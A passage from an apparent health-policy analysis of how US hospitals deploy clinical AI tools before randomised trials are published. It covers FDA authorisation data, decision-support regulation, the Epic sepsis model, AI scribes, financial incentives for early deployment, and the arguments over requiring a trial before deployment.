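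The third is that only 2.4% of devices with clinical studies had data from a randomised trial. Stanford HAI credits this figure to Singh and colleagues' analysis of 1,016 authorisations. But the same percentage appears in Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, which gives the numbers behind it and may be the real source. Windecker's team read the FDA's public documents on 903 devices. They found a clinical study reported for 505, a statement that there had been none for 218, and no mention either way for 180.

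The share of devices with strong evidence changes a great deal with the denominator:

| What the researchers found | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 devices with a randomised study | 903 devices | 1.3% |
| The same 12 | 505 devices with any clinical study | 2.4% |
| The same 12 | 246 devices whose documents gave the study's design | 4.9% |
| 34 devices linked to a registered trial | 1,357 devices | 2.5% |
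| 3 devices with a trial of patient outcomes | 1,357 devices | 0.2% |

The first three rows are from Windecker and colleagues and the last two from Abulibdeh and colleagues. The 4.9% is useful because the documents for 259 devices mentioned a clinical study without describing its design, and a few of those may have been randomised.

The 0.2% figure is probably too low. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for registered trials through links in the FDA's summaries of each device. A trial that began after authorisation, or that a university ran in another country, could easily have no such link. Their title states that three devices were "actually tested on patient outcomes", but their method can't rule out others. Even if they missed nine trials out of ten, only about 2% of the devices would have been in a trial.

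The FDA's 510(k) process usually doesn't require a new clinical trial. A company has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Alshahrani found that 96.2% of the authorisations came through this route.

The low percentages seem reasonable for some devices. About a quarter of the entries (399) are imaging systems, such as ultrasound machines and scanners, with AI built in, for example to make the picture clearer. Few people would expect a hospital to wait for a trial that measured deaths before buying such a machine. The low percentages are more worrying for software that gives clinicians a diagnosis.

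Windecker and colleagues also found that 13 of the 43 devices recalled by their manufacturers (30%) had reported a clinical study, compared with 57% of those still available. Two-thirds of the recalled devices included hardware, compared with a quarter of the others, so the difference might not be only because testing catches faults before a device goes on sale.

### What "before deployment" means

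In this field, deployment means putting a tool into routine care, outside a study that could stop its use. Authorisation alone does not count as deployment. A tool has trial evidence before deployment if researchers have made a result from a randomised trial public by the time the tool is deployed. Four kinds of case are hard to classify under this definition.

If a hospital gives an AI scribe to 50 doctors for a three-month pilot, and the doctors will keep it whatever happens, the hospital has deployed it from the first day. If managers have instead set a date to decide whether to keep the scribe, and would withdraw it after bad results, the pilot is a study, though a weak one without a control group.

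A device that the FDA has cleared is not deployed until someone uses it. Stanford HAI notes that financial, operational and institutional obstacles often keep authorised devices out of hospitals. Counts of authorised devices therefore show how many tools hospitals could start using without a trial, not how many they have started using. A company that runs its trial after clearance but before the first sale still has trial evidence when the device is deployed.

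The third case is a tool that comes with a hospital's electronic record system. The supplier may ship a risk score to hundreds of hospitals in one update, but the score affects no patient until staff can see it. The period when it runs hidden is silent running. Deployment begins when the score appears on clinicians' screens, even if it appears by default and nobody at the hospital decided to turn it on. The deployment date will therefore differ between hospitals.

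Trial evidence is hardest to assess when a tested tool has a new version. MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara, while Stanford HAI's list of products cleared by the FDA includes version 2.1.0, from 2024. If a trial counts only for the exact version tested, MASAI provides no evidence for what a hospital can now buy. But hardly any tool would ever have evidence under that rule, since software changes faster than researchers can publish. If a trial counts for every product with the same name, a company could run one trial and then sell anything under that name as tested.

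A trial result from an earlier version of a tool should probably still count if a careful trial protocol would have allowed the change, such as recalibrating a score, and if the new version does at least as well on the same past cases. A new underlying model should need new evidence. The FDA similarly lets a company describe planned changes in advance and then make them without a new authorisation. About 10% of clearances in 2025 included such a plan.

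Buyers can apply this rule only to trials that name the version tested. Zhong and colleagues reviewed 19 primary care trials, 12 of which named the version.

### Which came first

There is no agreed threshold for wide use, so this table gives early firm evidence of it for each tool:

| Tool | Evidence of use in routine care | First randomised result |
|---|---|---|
| AI scribes | About 100 US health systems had one supplier's product at the start of 2025 | 2025, on time and burnout |
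| AI Consult | An earlier version was in use at Penda before the 2025 study | 2025, on clinicians' errors; June 2026, on patient outcomes |
| Epic sepsis model | Hundreds of US hospitals by June 2021 | August 2021, in one emergency department |
| TREWS sepsis alert | 13 Cleveland Clinic hospitals in 2025 | None cited by Stanford HAI |
| Polyp-marking software | Most US authorisations date from 2023 or later | 2019, on detection rates |

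Scribes are the clearest example of tools being used before there was trial evidence. Abridge, the supplier in the table, grew from about 100 health systems to more than 150 during 2025, when the first randomised results appeared. Hospitals that bought early had to rely on one another's reports. Stanford HAI lists several, including an 83% reduction in "note-writing effort" at Sharp HealthCare and 23% less time on notes at MaineHealth. In the randomised trial at UCLA, the better of the two scribes reduced time on notes by only 9.5%.

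AI Consult is a better example of how to deploy a tool. Penda randomised its clinicians when it introduced the automatic version, so the first results came from its first months of large-scale use.

The 2022 TREWS paper predates the alert's deployment at the Cleveland Clinic. Stanford HAI links to the paper but presents an 18.7% relative fall in sepsis deaths as an outcome of that deployment. The paper's evidence comes from the non-randomised comparison of prompt and slow responses described earlier.

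#### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built a model into its software that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis from data already in the record. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model before any outside group had published a large test of its accuracy.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) carried out such a test in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. The AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that the company had reported.

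At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 843 of the 2,552 stays in which the patient developed sepsis (33%) and missed the other 67%. It would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18% of all stays. In 88% of those 6,971 stays, the patient did not have sepsis.

The 67% describes the model's performance, not the care patients received, because doctors can recognise sepsis without an alert. What matters for patients is how often the model caught a case that doctors were slow to treat, which happened in 183 stays, or 7% of those with sepsis.

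The first randomised evidence on whether the model improved care came two months later. Tarabichi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*, randomised 598 patients in a Cleveland emergency department and found that antibiotics came about 40 minutes sooner when staff could see the warnings. The model had been inaccurate at another hospital, but even a poor alert can help if it prompts staff to act on the cases it does catch. Most hospitals that used the model had switched it on before either result was available.

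### Checks that hospitals run themselves

A hospital that can't wait for a trial can at least test a tool on its own patients' data. In *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals*, Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 national survey. Of these hospitals, 65% used AI or other predictive models. Among the users, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had checked for bias, meaning worse results for some groups of patients than others.

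Of every 100 hospitals that answered the survey, 65 used a model, about 40 had tested its accuracy locally, and about 29 had tested it for bias. About 25 therefore used a model without reporting a local test of accuracy. The survey relied on hospitals' own accounts and couldn't show how thorough the tests were.

Most users (79%) got their models from the supplier of their record system, such as Epic. Local checks are especially useful for these models because the Michigan results show that a supplier's accuracy figures can differ greatly from the accuracy a hospital gets. But a model can pass both checks without helping any patients.

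### Well-tested tools with less use

Trials and devices are concentrated in different specialties. Of the 41 trials that Plana and colleagues found, 16 were in gastroenterology, mostly testing endoscopy software, and one was in radiology. Radiology has 1,230 of the 1,614 entries on the FDA's list, while gastroenterology and urology together have 27.

Polyp-marking software is the reverse of the scribe case. Its first randomised results appeared in 2019, more than a dozen trials had followed by the end of 2021, and American regulators authorised most of the products after that. The list gained only four gastroenterology and urology entries from 2020 to 2022, but 22 from 2023 to mid-2026, including 16 for polyp detection.

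AI tools that read medical images have been tested in good trials, but they don't seem to be the most widely adopted kind. Stanford HAI describes prospective trials as the kind of evidence hospitals require before adopting imaging AI. Yet its account of large deployments in 2025 covers scribes, sepsis alerts and language models built into patient records, and doesn't mention software for mammography or colonoscopy. This is only indirect evidence of low use, because a clinic can use such software for years without publishing anything. But scribes spread faster than any other kind of clinical AI that year, and most hospitals that bought them did so without randomised evidence.

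## Why health systems deploy before trials are published

American hospitals can legally deploy many AI tools that nobody has tested in a trial. A hospital that waits for trial results may give up savings and leave tired staff without help. The legal rules are public, but the evidence on financial returns is weaker because most figures come from companies or from health systems that have already bought the tools.

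### Device law

Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is equivalent to an older product. The older product may have taken the same route, so neither may have been through a trial. A company can also claim equivalence to a rival's well-tested product without repeating the rival's trial, which gives all companies less reason to pay for one.

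*AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, 2025), the report of a meeting held by the medical journal *JAMA*, notes that some routes, such as the one for new kinds of device, do require an evaluation. Even then, a company doesn't necessarily have to show that patients do better.

Other software isn't legally a device at all. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts administrative software and some decision support. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that is not legally binding, explains the four conditions that decision support must meet to be exempt:

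- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
- It works from medical information, such as symptoms, single test results and guidelines.
- It makes recommendations to a health professional, not a patient, and doesn't replace or direct the professional's judgement.
- It lets the professional check the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

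The agency gives dozens of examples, including these:

| What the software does | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marks abnormalities on a scan | Device | It analyses an image |
| Warns staff that a patient may have sepsis | Device | The decision is urgent |
| Predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours | Device | The decision is urgent |
| Predicts such events in the longer term from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | It gives one answer, but the clinician has time to check it |
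| Recommends one antibiotic, based on symptoms and history | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | Only one option is appropriate |
| Lists treatments for heart failure from guidelines | Not a device, if the clinician can check the basis | It meets all four conditions |

The two middle rows with no enforcement reflect a change the FDA made in January 2026. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA has softened its position on single recommendations but kept its overall approach. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) calls the agency's recent actions a significant shift and adds that the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of device software on 7 January. Both descriptions are fair, because image readers and urgent alerts are still devices, but the change could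 matter a great deal for language models, which often give one best answer instead of a list.

The guidance doesn't mention scribes. A scribe that only drafts notes looks like administrative software, which the Cures Act exempts. But some scribes also suggest diagnoses or treatments, as Angus and colleagues note, and the four conditions would apply to those suggestions. AI Consult, the Kenyan tool, would be hard to classify under American rules. It comments on a clinician's written notes, which seems to fit the first three conditions. But some of its advice is urgent, such as giving oxygen to an infant, and the FDA assumes clinicians don't have time to check the basis of urgent advice.

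The fourth condition rests on the assumption that clinicians will use their own judgement if they can check the basis of advice. Chanda and colleagues' study of skin-disease questions gives some reason to doubt this, because physicians often abandoned a correct answer when a cited passage seemed to support the tool's wrong one.

A different federal office oversees tools in electronic records that aren't devices, and it runs a voluntary certification scheme for them. According to Angus and colleagues, the scheme covers matters such as transparency, risk management and fairness. They also found that none of the monitoring standards proposed so far for medical AI addresses whether a tool improves patients' health.

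Angus and colleagues contrast the United States, where the Biden and Trump administrations both reduced the regulatory burden, with the European Union, which has enacted a comprehensive framework with more oversight. More oversight doesn't necessarily mean a randomised trial, though. *Kenya Pushes Clinical-Level Oversight for AI Tools in Healthcare* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board was still drafting rules for health AI in May 2026. The AI Consult trial had enrolled its last patient almost ten months earlier.

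These rules explain why hospitals are able to deploy first, but not why they want to.

### Quality improvement or research

An American hospital that does research on people normally needs approval from an ethics committee, called an institutional review board, and often the participants' consent. A project that counts only as quality improvement usually needs neither.

*How to Determine if a Project Is Human Subjects Research* describes how research usually differs from quality improvement. Research aims to produce knowledge that applies elsewhere, follows a fixed protocol and may randomise people. Quality improvement aims to make a local service better, can change along the way and usually doesn't randomise anyone.

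A hospital may need no ethics review to give an untested tool to all its doctors. It is more likely to need one if it gives the tool to a randomly chosen half of them to find out whether it helps, even though this exposes fewer patients to the tool.

*Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* describes a health system that treated its pilot as quality improvement. It tried an AI scribe with a small group of advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. The team in charge, which included lawyers and senior physicians, did not seek ethics review, nor had the organisers of an earlier pilot with physicians. The team's reason was that the project was meant to assess workflow and address a union's concerns, not to produce generalisable knowledge. An existing committee oversaw consent and privacy. But the results were useful enough to other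 health systems to publish, which shows how much the classification as quality improvement depends on the stated purpose.

Angus and colleagues describe two views of evaluating a tool that a hospital has deployed. In the first, deploying a tool is part of running a hospital, so checking how it went is quality improvement. In the second, the hospital doesn't know whether the tool works and is gathering knowledge that will help future patients, so the evaluation is research, even if it is also quality improvement. Hospitals currently take both approaches. *Modernizing the Institutional Review Board Process for Implementation Science* calls the categories subjective and says that the threshold for sending a project to a review board could vary between institutions. A 2015 paper, *Ethical oversight in quality improvement and quality improvement research*, reports that review times for the same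 project also vary widely.

A study labelled quality improvement can still be randomised and undergo ethics review. The first AI Consult study, which Penda and OpenAI called quality improvement, randomised clinicians. It also had approval from an ethics committee and Kenya's health ministry, according to Citizen Digital's *AI tool cuts diagnostic errors by 16% in Kenyan clinics, study finds*.

Patients don't necessarily refuse to join trials, either. In the later study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, only 322 of 10,913 eligible patients (3%) declined. The researchers excluded another 570 because the patients' clinical officers had not consented. Recruitment was still a lot of work, since staff had to screen 17,626 people in under three months.

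The rules clearly give hospitals a reason to avoid calling a project research, and the scribe pilot shows one health system using the exemption. It's much less clear how many hospitals would run a trial if ethics review were quicker, since those without money for a trial still wouldn't run one.

### Features that come with the record system

Parkview Health in Indiana introduced an AI scribe across its whole system in early 2025. That October, it released 18 generative AI features in its Epic record system at once, to all its providers in clinics, emergency departments and wards. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI pilot era is over for health systems*, the amount of text processed each month was about 50 times higher by January 2026 than before the October release. This figure is Parkview's own and does not measure any benefit.

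Most American hospitals that use predictive models get them from the company that supplies their health record system. That company is a convenient source because it already has a contract and access to the data, and its features appear in software that staff open every day. Angus and colleagues say that AI tools built into record systems are widely available partly because some are outside the FDA's oversight and partly because turning them on can seem cheap.

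Purchasing rules can strengthen this preference. At Parkview, anyone who asks for a new AI tool must first say whether an existing supplier offers something comparable. This saves money and limits the number of products in use. But unless the hospital compares evidence as well as features, it could choose an untested tool from an existing supplier over a well-tested one from a new company.

The October release took considerable staff time. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Parkview prepared for it as if it were launching a new record system, with training for each department, and that its informatics team cut back routine support for clinics. Randomising the order in which departments got the features would probably have added little work by comparison. Releasing 18 features together also makes it hard to tell which of them, if any, caused a later change, such as patients going home sooner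 in November.

Few hospitals are equipped to check a supplier's claims. Hossein Estiri, a medical AI researcher at Harvard, argues in *The Opportunity Cost of Market Narratives in Health Care AI* (2026), a commentary published by the National Academy of Medicine, that a hospital unable to test a product on its own patients comes to depend on the supplier's promises. According to Angus and colleagues, Robert Califf, a former head of the FDA, doubted that any American health system could properly validate an AI algorithm in clinical use. That sounds too strong, since most hospitals using predictive models reported in the 2023 national survey that they had checked accuracy locally. But accuracy is only the first step towards helping a patient, and Califf's remark is more plausible if it refers to the later steps.

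Adoption patterns suggest this pressure is real. Angus and colleagues say that clinical AI has spread more slowly outside imaging and record systems, mainly because hospitals don't think the other tools are worth the money. A report by the American Medical Association and the Digital Medicine Society estimates that roughly 60% of clinical AI pilots never lead to sustained use. Hospitals therefore turn down many tools, but a feature that arrives with the record system faces less scrutiny because nobody has to make a separate case for buying it.

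### Money

According to Angus and colleagues, American insurers don't pay for most AI tools, and when they do, they don't cover the full cost. A hospital therefore has to recover the money in other ways. An AI scribe might free enough time for an extra appointment, or produce a fuller note that supports a higher bill. Either would bring in income within the budget year, whether or not patients got healthier.

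Suppose an AI scribe costs $2,000 per doctor per year and a visit brings in $100. Twenty extra visits a year, or fewer than one every two weeks, would cover the licence. Software that prevents a stroke five years from now might be worth far more to the patient, but the hospital that paid for it may receive none of the savings.

A trial has the opposite problem, because one hospital pays for it and every hospital can use the result. Suppose the hospital has 200 doctors, so the licences cost $400,000 a year. A trial would cost $1 million and have a 30% chance of showing that the scribe isn't worth having, which would save the hospital three years of fees, or $1.2 million. On average, the trial would save the hospital 30% of that, or $360,000, which is much less than it costs. If 100 similar hospitals acted on the result, they would save an average of $36 million in total. But each would do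 better to let another hospital pay, so the trial may never happen.

These numbers are invented, but Angus and colleagues warn that collecting the outcome data for a real evaluation can cost more than developing the tool did. They also find that nobody is clearly responsible for doing it. Developers whose tools don't need FDA clearance will probably test only what they plan to advertise. For example, a company that sells billing software may measure its effect on revenue but not on patients' health. Hospitals often lack the money or expertise, and government grants pay for only some evaluations.

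Fixed-price licences give hospitals another reason to deploy widely. GE HealthCare's *I reviewed 160 healthcare AI papers*, a blog post from a company that sells imaging equipment, bases its conclusions about economic value on only 21 studies. It reports that the value is clearest when a hospital scans many patients and pays a fixed price. Each extra use is then free, and having a control group means not using the tool on some patients even though the hospital has already paid for it.

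According to the same post, American imaging departments got an established set of billing codes for AI-assisted imaging in 2026. Payment for using these tools could make more of them affordable, but it doesn't fund the work of showing that they help. *Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (2024) argues more generally that regulation, payment and business models are poorly aligned, so AI may raise costs without improving outcomes.

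There is good evidence that hospitals expect a financial return, but weaker evidence that they get one. Mark Mabus, Parkview's chief medical informatics officer, gives efficiency and return on investment as reasons for every health system to use generative AI. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh, which uses a scribe and software for remote nursing, recorded savings of 50 minutes per nurse per shift and projected that insurance claims would be 5% more accurate. Both figures come from the hospital. The scribe in the Wisconsin trial saved only about 20 minutes a day, though for clinicians whose work differed from the nurses'.

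Disappointing returns are common in other industries too. The National Academy of Medicine commentary cites an IBM survey of chief executives in which only 25% of AI projects had delivered the expected return over three years. Hospitals buy based on the returns they expect, so a tool can spread for years before anyone finds out it doesn't pay.

### Staff

Where clinicians are scarce, waiting for a trial has an obvious downside. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD, according to *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Clinical officers often have to make difficult decisions without a senior colleague to ask, so without a language model they may have no second opinion.

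In the United States, the pressure comes more from burnout and paperwork. In a 2026 survey, 70% of physicians saw AI as a way to automate tasks that contribute to burnout, according to AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026). A hospital competing for doctors has good reason to offer an AI scribe, even if the trials showing relief from burnout rely on doctors' self-reports.

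Many doctors are also using AI already. The AMA reports that 81% use it professionally, up from 38% in 2023. O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, gives the share who use it for each task:

| Task | Share of physicians |
|---|---|
| Summarising medical research and standards of care | 39% |
| Writing discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes | 30% |
| Documenting billing codes, charts or visit notes | 28% |
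| Drafting replies to patients' messages | 19% |
| Help with diagnosis | 17% |

So the 81% mostly reflects physicians using AI for reading and paperwork, and fewer than one in five use it to help with a diagnosis. The 81% may also overstate use, because *Physicians' AI use doubles in 3 years* (Becker's Physician Leadership, 2026) at one point describes it as "awareness or use".

Doctors can open a chatbot on their own phones without a hospital's permission. A manager may therefore see a choice between a tool the hospital has approved, with privacy protections in the contract, and tools it knows nothing about. This is a reasonable argument for providing something quickly, but the published survey figures don't show how often it applies, because they don't separate doctors' own chatbots from software supplied by employers. OpenEvidence's own estimate is that 40% of American doctors use its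 medical search tool daily. O'Reilly, who quotes this estimate, writes for the AMA, whose journals have a content agreement with the company.

There is good evidence that doctors want less paperwork, but not that they want hospitals to skip the trials. In the AMA survey, 88% of physicians said that robust validation of safety and efficacy was critical for wider adoption, and strong clinical evidence was among the kinds of support they mentioned most. Staff also differ in how much they use AI tools. At Parkview, about a third of providers use them heavily, a third occasionally, and a third hardly at all, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

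### What researchers gain from running trials

Health systems sometimes deploy AI before trials are published because nobody is running the trials. Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg argued in *Nature Medicine* in April 2026 that research funding may favour novelty and performance scores over rigorous tests of clinical benefit, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Is AI actually improving care outcomes?*. ICT&health's *AI in healthcare* (2026), another account of the article, reports that researchers struggled for years to win clinicians over, and the funding incentives may date from that time. Wiens says adoption has since been swift and sometimes poorly scrutinised.

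*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* similarly argues that a study in which AI outperforms physicians can lead to a prestigious publication and press coverage, while a study of physicians working with AI makes a less dramatic story. The o1-preview study is of the first kind, as it had no group of clinicians using the model.

Trials are also slow. The Swedish mammography trial took about five years from first enrolment to final results. In that time, a team with access to old scans could have published several retrospective validations, which would help a young researcher find a job more than one unfinished trial would.

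These are mostly researchers' impressions of their own field, and some evidence contradicts them. The mammography trial appeared in *The Lancet* and the Kenyan trial in *Nature Medicine*, so leading journals publish large live trials, including one that found no significant benefit. The shortage of trials may have more to do with the money and years needed to finish one than with editors' preferences. Researchers could test this by comparing how often funders accept proposals for new models with how often they accept proposals for trials of existing ones.

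### Losing the control group

Once all clinicians have a tool, researchers can no longer compare those who have it with those who have never used it. The AI scribe trial at Duke University, for example, could only compare one scribe with another.

Taking the tool away from some clinicians doesn't fully solve the problem. Anything they learned from it would make it look less useful than it is, and any skills they lost by relying on it would make it look more useful.

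Clinicians may also refuse to give a tool up, as interviews after the Wisconsin scribe trial suggest. Lawyers could object to withdrawing it too. Angus and colleagues suggest that as the benefits of AI tools become established, a doctor or hospital could be liable for failing to use one. There is little case law so far, but courts often judge doctors by what other doctors do, so a tool could become the expected standard because it is common, even if no trial has shown a benefit.

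A hospital that has already deployed a tool can still test it by choosing at random which clinicians to encourage to use it. This is better than comparing keen users with colleagues who ignore the tool, because keen users may differ in other ways, such as being younger or less busy. Parkview plans more training for the two-thirds of providers who use its tools only occasionally or hardly at all, and it could choose at random who gets the training first.

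This works, but it takes many more patients. Suppose that only the patients of heavy users benefit, and that training raises the share of heavy users from a third to a half, roughly what Mabus hopes for. The share would then differ by one-sixth between the trained and untrained groups. If Parkview had run a trial before the release, giving the tools to only one group of providers, and a third of that group had become heavy users, the difference would have been one-third. Halving the difference in use halves the measured effect, which then takes about four times as many patients to detect. A trial that needed 9,000 patients before deployment would need about 36,000 afterwards.

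Hospitals can still test the next tool they add. Angus and colleagues recommend that hospitals routinely introduce tools in stages, in random order. If the next tool is an update, a staged rollout will show whether the new version is better than the old one, but not whether either is better than having no tool.

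## The arguments over requiring a trial before deployment

The strictest rule would bar hospitals from putting an AI tool into routine care until a randomised trial has shown that it helps patients or, if its purpose is to save time, does them no harm. Few researchers defend this rule for every tool. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Jenna Wiens and Anna Goldenberg's *Nature Medicine* article calls for more randomised trials, more attention to patients' outcomes and continued monitoring after deployment. But ICT&health reports that Wiens doesn't argue for slowing innovation altogether. In their report of the *JAMA* meeting, Angus and colleagues want robust evidence about patients' health but call it "quite impractical" to rely by default on randomised trials as they are now run.

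Both sides therefore use premises from the same people, and some of those premises are much stronger for one kind of tool than for another.

### The case for a trial first

The argument for waiting has four premises:

1. A tool's accuracy doesn't show whether it will help patients.
2. Without a control group, a hospital can miss the harm a tool does.
3. Hospitals find it hard to withdraw a tool once staff use it routinely.
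4. Researchers can run adequate trials at a reasonable cost.

If all four are true, a hospital that deploys first takes a risk it could have avoided.

#### Accuracy and benefit

An accurate model can harm patients and look even more accurate as a result. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give the example of a hospital that offers radiotherapy to everyone with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing, then treats only the patients with the best predicted survival, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. With invented numbers, the result could look like this:

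| | Patients | Alive at six months, before the model | Alive at six months, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| Fast-growing tumour | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| AUC of the model | | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, while the AUC rises because the gap between the two groups has widened. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple setting, where the hospital used to treat either everybody or nobody and the model divides patients into two groups. Conversely, if a model leads doctors to treat high-risk patients they used to leave untreated, and the treatment works, fewer of those patients have the predicted crisis and the AUC falls.

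They also prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after deployment, doctors who acted on its predictions can't have changed the outcomes, so the model was useless for their decisions. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the patients to whom it assigns a 20% risk go on to have the event.

Accuracy still matters. A sepsis score that does no better than chance can't help anybody, and a hospital can reject it without a trial. Accuracy can also be nearly enough when earlier trials have covered the steps between a tool's output and its effect on patients. For example, a tool that finds more cases of a condition will probably help if doctors reliably treat the condition once they see it and trials have shown that the treatment works. The premise that accuracy doesn't establish benefit is strongest for sepsis alerts, because the proofs concern models that predict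 an outcome and so influence who gets treated. It is also strong for treatment advisers, because doctors given a good adviser often fail to use its advice. It matters less for a scribe, because an accurate note is most of what the doctor wants.

#### Harm without a control group

Kidney alerts show how much randomised and non-randomised evidence can differ. These alerts warn doctors when a blood test suggests that a patient's kidneys are suddenly failing. They follow a fixed rule and don't use AI, but they work in the same way as a sepsis alert. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* counts ten earlier non-randomised studies, seven of which reported better outcomes, such as fewer deaths or shorter stays. Three randomised trials found less benefit. One found more deaths with the alerts in non-teaching hospitals, and another found more dialysis among patients on surgical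 wards. *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2024) pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths, although the kidney injury was less likely to get worse.

A before-and-after comparison can easily hide a small harm. Suppose better staffing would have cut a ward's death rate from 10% to 9%, but a new alert distracts nurses and adds half a percentage point. The hospital sees the rate fall to 9.5% and credits the alert.

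The extra deaths and dialysis in the kidney trials appeared in subgroups, where chance differences are common, so they are weak evidence of harm. Non-randomised methods can also be better than a simple before-and-after comparison. Angus and colleagues recommend interrupted time series, in which researchers measure an outcome every month and check whether its trend changes when the tool arrives. This could detect a large, sudden harm. But it can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of anything else that changed in the same month, and hospitals often introduce a tool together with training and new procedures.

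A control group matters most when the harm looks like ordinary illness. If a patient with sepsis dies, nobody can tell from that death alone whether an AI alert contributed. When an AI scribe records the wrong dose, a reviewer can find the mistake by comparing the note with a recording. An AI tool that recommends treatment can cause both kinds of harm. Reviewers can identify a dangerous recommendation, but not the diagnosis a clinician would have thought of if they hadn't been reading the screen.

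#### Withdrawing a tool

A hospital can switch off software in minutes, unlike a hip implant, but it is hard to know when to do so. Angus and colleagues argue that a health system without enough patients, data and expertise can't work out whether a tool is helping, and so can't tell when to drop it. A tool that has no effect also gives nobody a reason to investigate it.

There is little evidence about how often hospitals keep tools they should have dropped. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many papers recommending that hospitals plan how to retire a model, but little direct evidence of how hospitals monitor, adapt or retire them. Hospitals do abandon some tools, since many pilots never lead to lasting use. The argument that hospitals will keep a tool they should drop is most convincing for AI scribes, because doctors say they would miss them, and less convincing for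 a sepsis alert that is usually wrong, which staff may be glad to lose.

#### Whether trials are feasible

Some hospitals already run randomised tests quickly and cheaply. NYU Langone Health in New York completed ten in one year at an annual cost of $350,000, or about $35,000 each, according to *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale*. Each involved several hundred to several thousand patients. Austrian, Mendoza and colleagues (2021), in *Applying A/B Testing to Clinical Decision Support*, describe how the hospital built such tests of alerts into its record system. (An A/B test randomly shows people one of two versions of something.)

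*Data‐Driven Implementation Trials* describes how NYU compared two versions of a reminder to vaccinate inpatients against flu. The new wording made little difference to how often the reminder appeared, so the team removed the button for dismissing it and stopped showing it in areas where staff were carrying out procedures. Reminders fell from 23.1 to 7.3 per patient per day, and doctors ordered as many vaccinations as before.

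These tests are cheap because the record system collects the outcomes automatically. But while it records vaccination orders, it often doesn't record whether a patient got better at home. Capacity is also limited. *Building to learn* reports that RapidEval, a unit that runs quick trials within a health system, received 51 applications and selected eight. Angus and colleagues add that a tool with many uses might need several trials.

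Whether a trial is feasible depends on the outcome it measures. A trial of an AI scribe can measure the effect on clinicians' time with fewer than 100 clinicians. Sepsis is common and deadly enough that a trial of a sepsis tool across a group of hospitals can measure the effect on deaths. But a trial of an AI tool that advises on treatment in primary care would need more than 100,000 patients to show an effect on deaths and hospital admissions, so a rule requiring such proof would in practice ban the tool. A trial could still test whether the tool improves clinicians' decisions.

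### The case for deploying and measuring

The opposing argument has five premises:

1. Models change faster than trials report.
2. A trial result from one place may not hold in another.
3. The clinician's final say limits the harm a tool can do.
4. Waiting deprives patients of the benefit.
5. Monitoring can catch what goes wrong.

Fosset and colleagues defend the first two in detail, although they still want a trial before deployment for new or high-risk models. Maw, Pandita and Burden (2026), in *Hospitalists Are Already Using AI*, regard adoption in hospitals as probably inevitable and put more weight on training staff and on monitoring and adapting the tools.

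#### Models change

The Kenyan trial of AI Consult is the clearest example of trial results lagging behind new models. It tested the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and its results appeared in June 2026. A study published the following month tested physicians with GPT-5.4. The Kenyan trial's paper, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, calls its result a "temporal benchmark" and predicts that newer versions will reason better and make fewer unsafe suggestions.

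However, a better model improves only the first link in the chain from output to patient. In the earlier example of six links that each let through 90% of cases, a perfect model would raise the share of cases that benefit only from 53% to 59%. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians fully followed only about a fifth of the red alerts that experts reviewed, and a newer model wouldn't necessarily change that. Hospitals can therefore still learn a lot from a trial of an old version about what limits the benefit.

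A trial of an old version can't show that the new version doesn't work, because a better version might help even if the old one made no measurable difference. If the old version did help, a new one that is at least as accurate probably will too.

The objection also applies to fewer tools than its supporters suggest. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) notes few examples of hospitals updating a model after deploying it. A sepsis score can stay the same for years, so a trial can finish while the score is still in use. Scribes and treatment advisers change much faster because they run on commercial language models.

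#### Local conditions

Fosset and colleagues cite research on models that predict how patients with schizophrenia will respond to treatment. The models did well in the setting where researchers had developed them but did little better than chance elsewhere. A tool's effect can also change within one organisation, as Korom and colleagues found when Penda's managers began pressing clinicians to use AI Consult.

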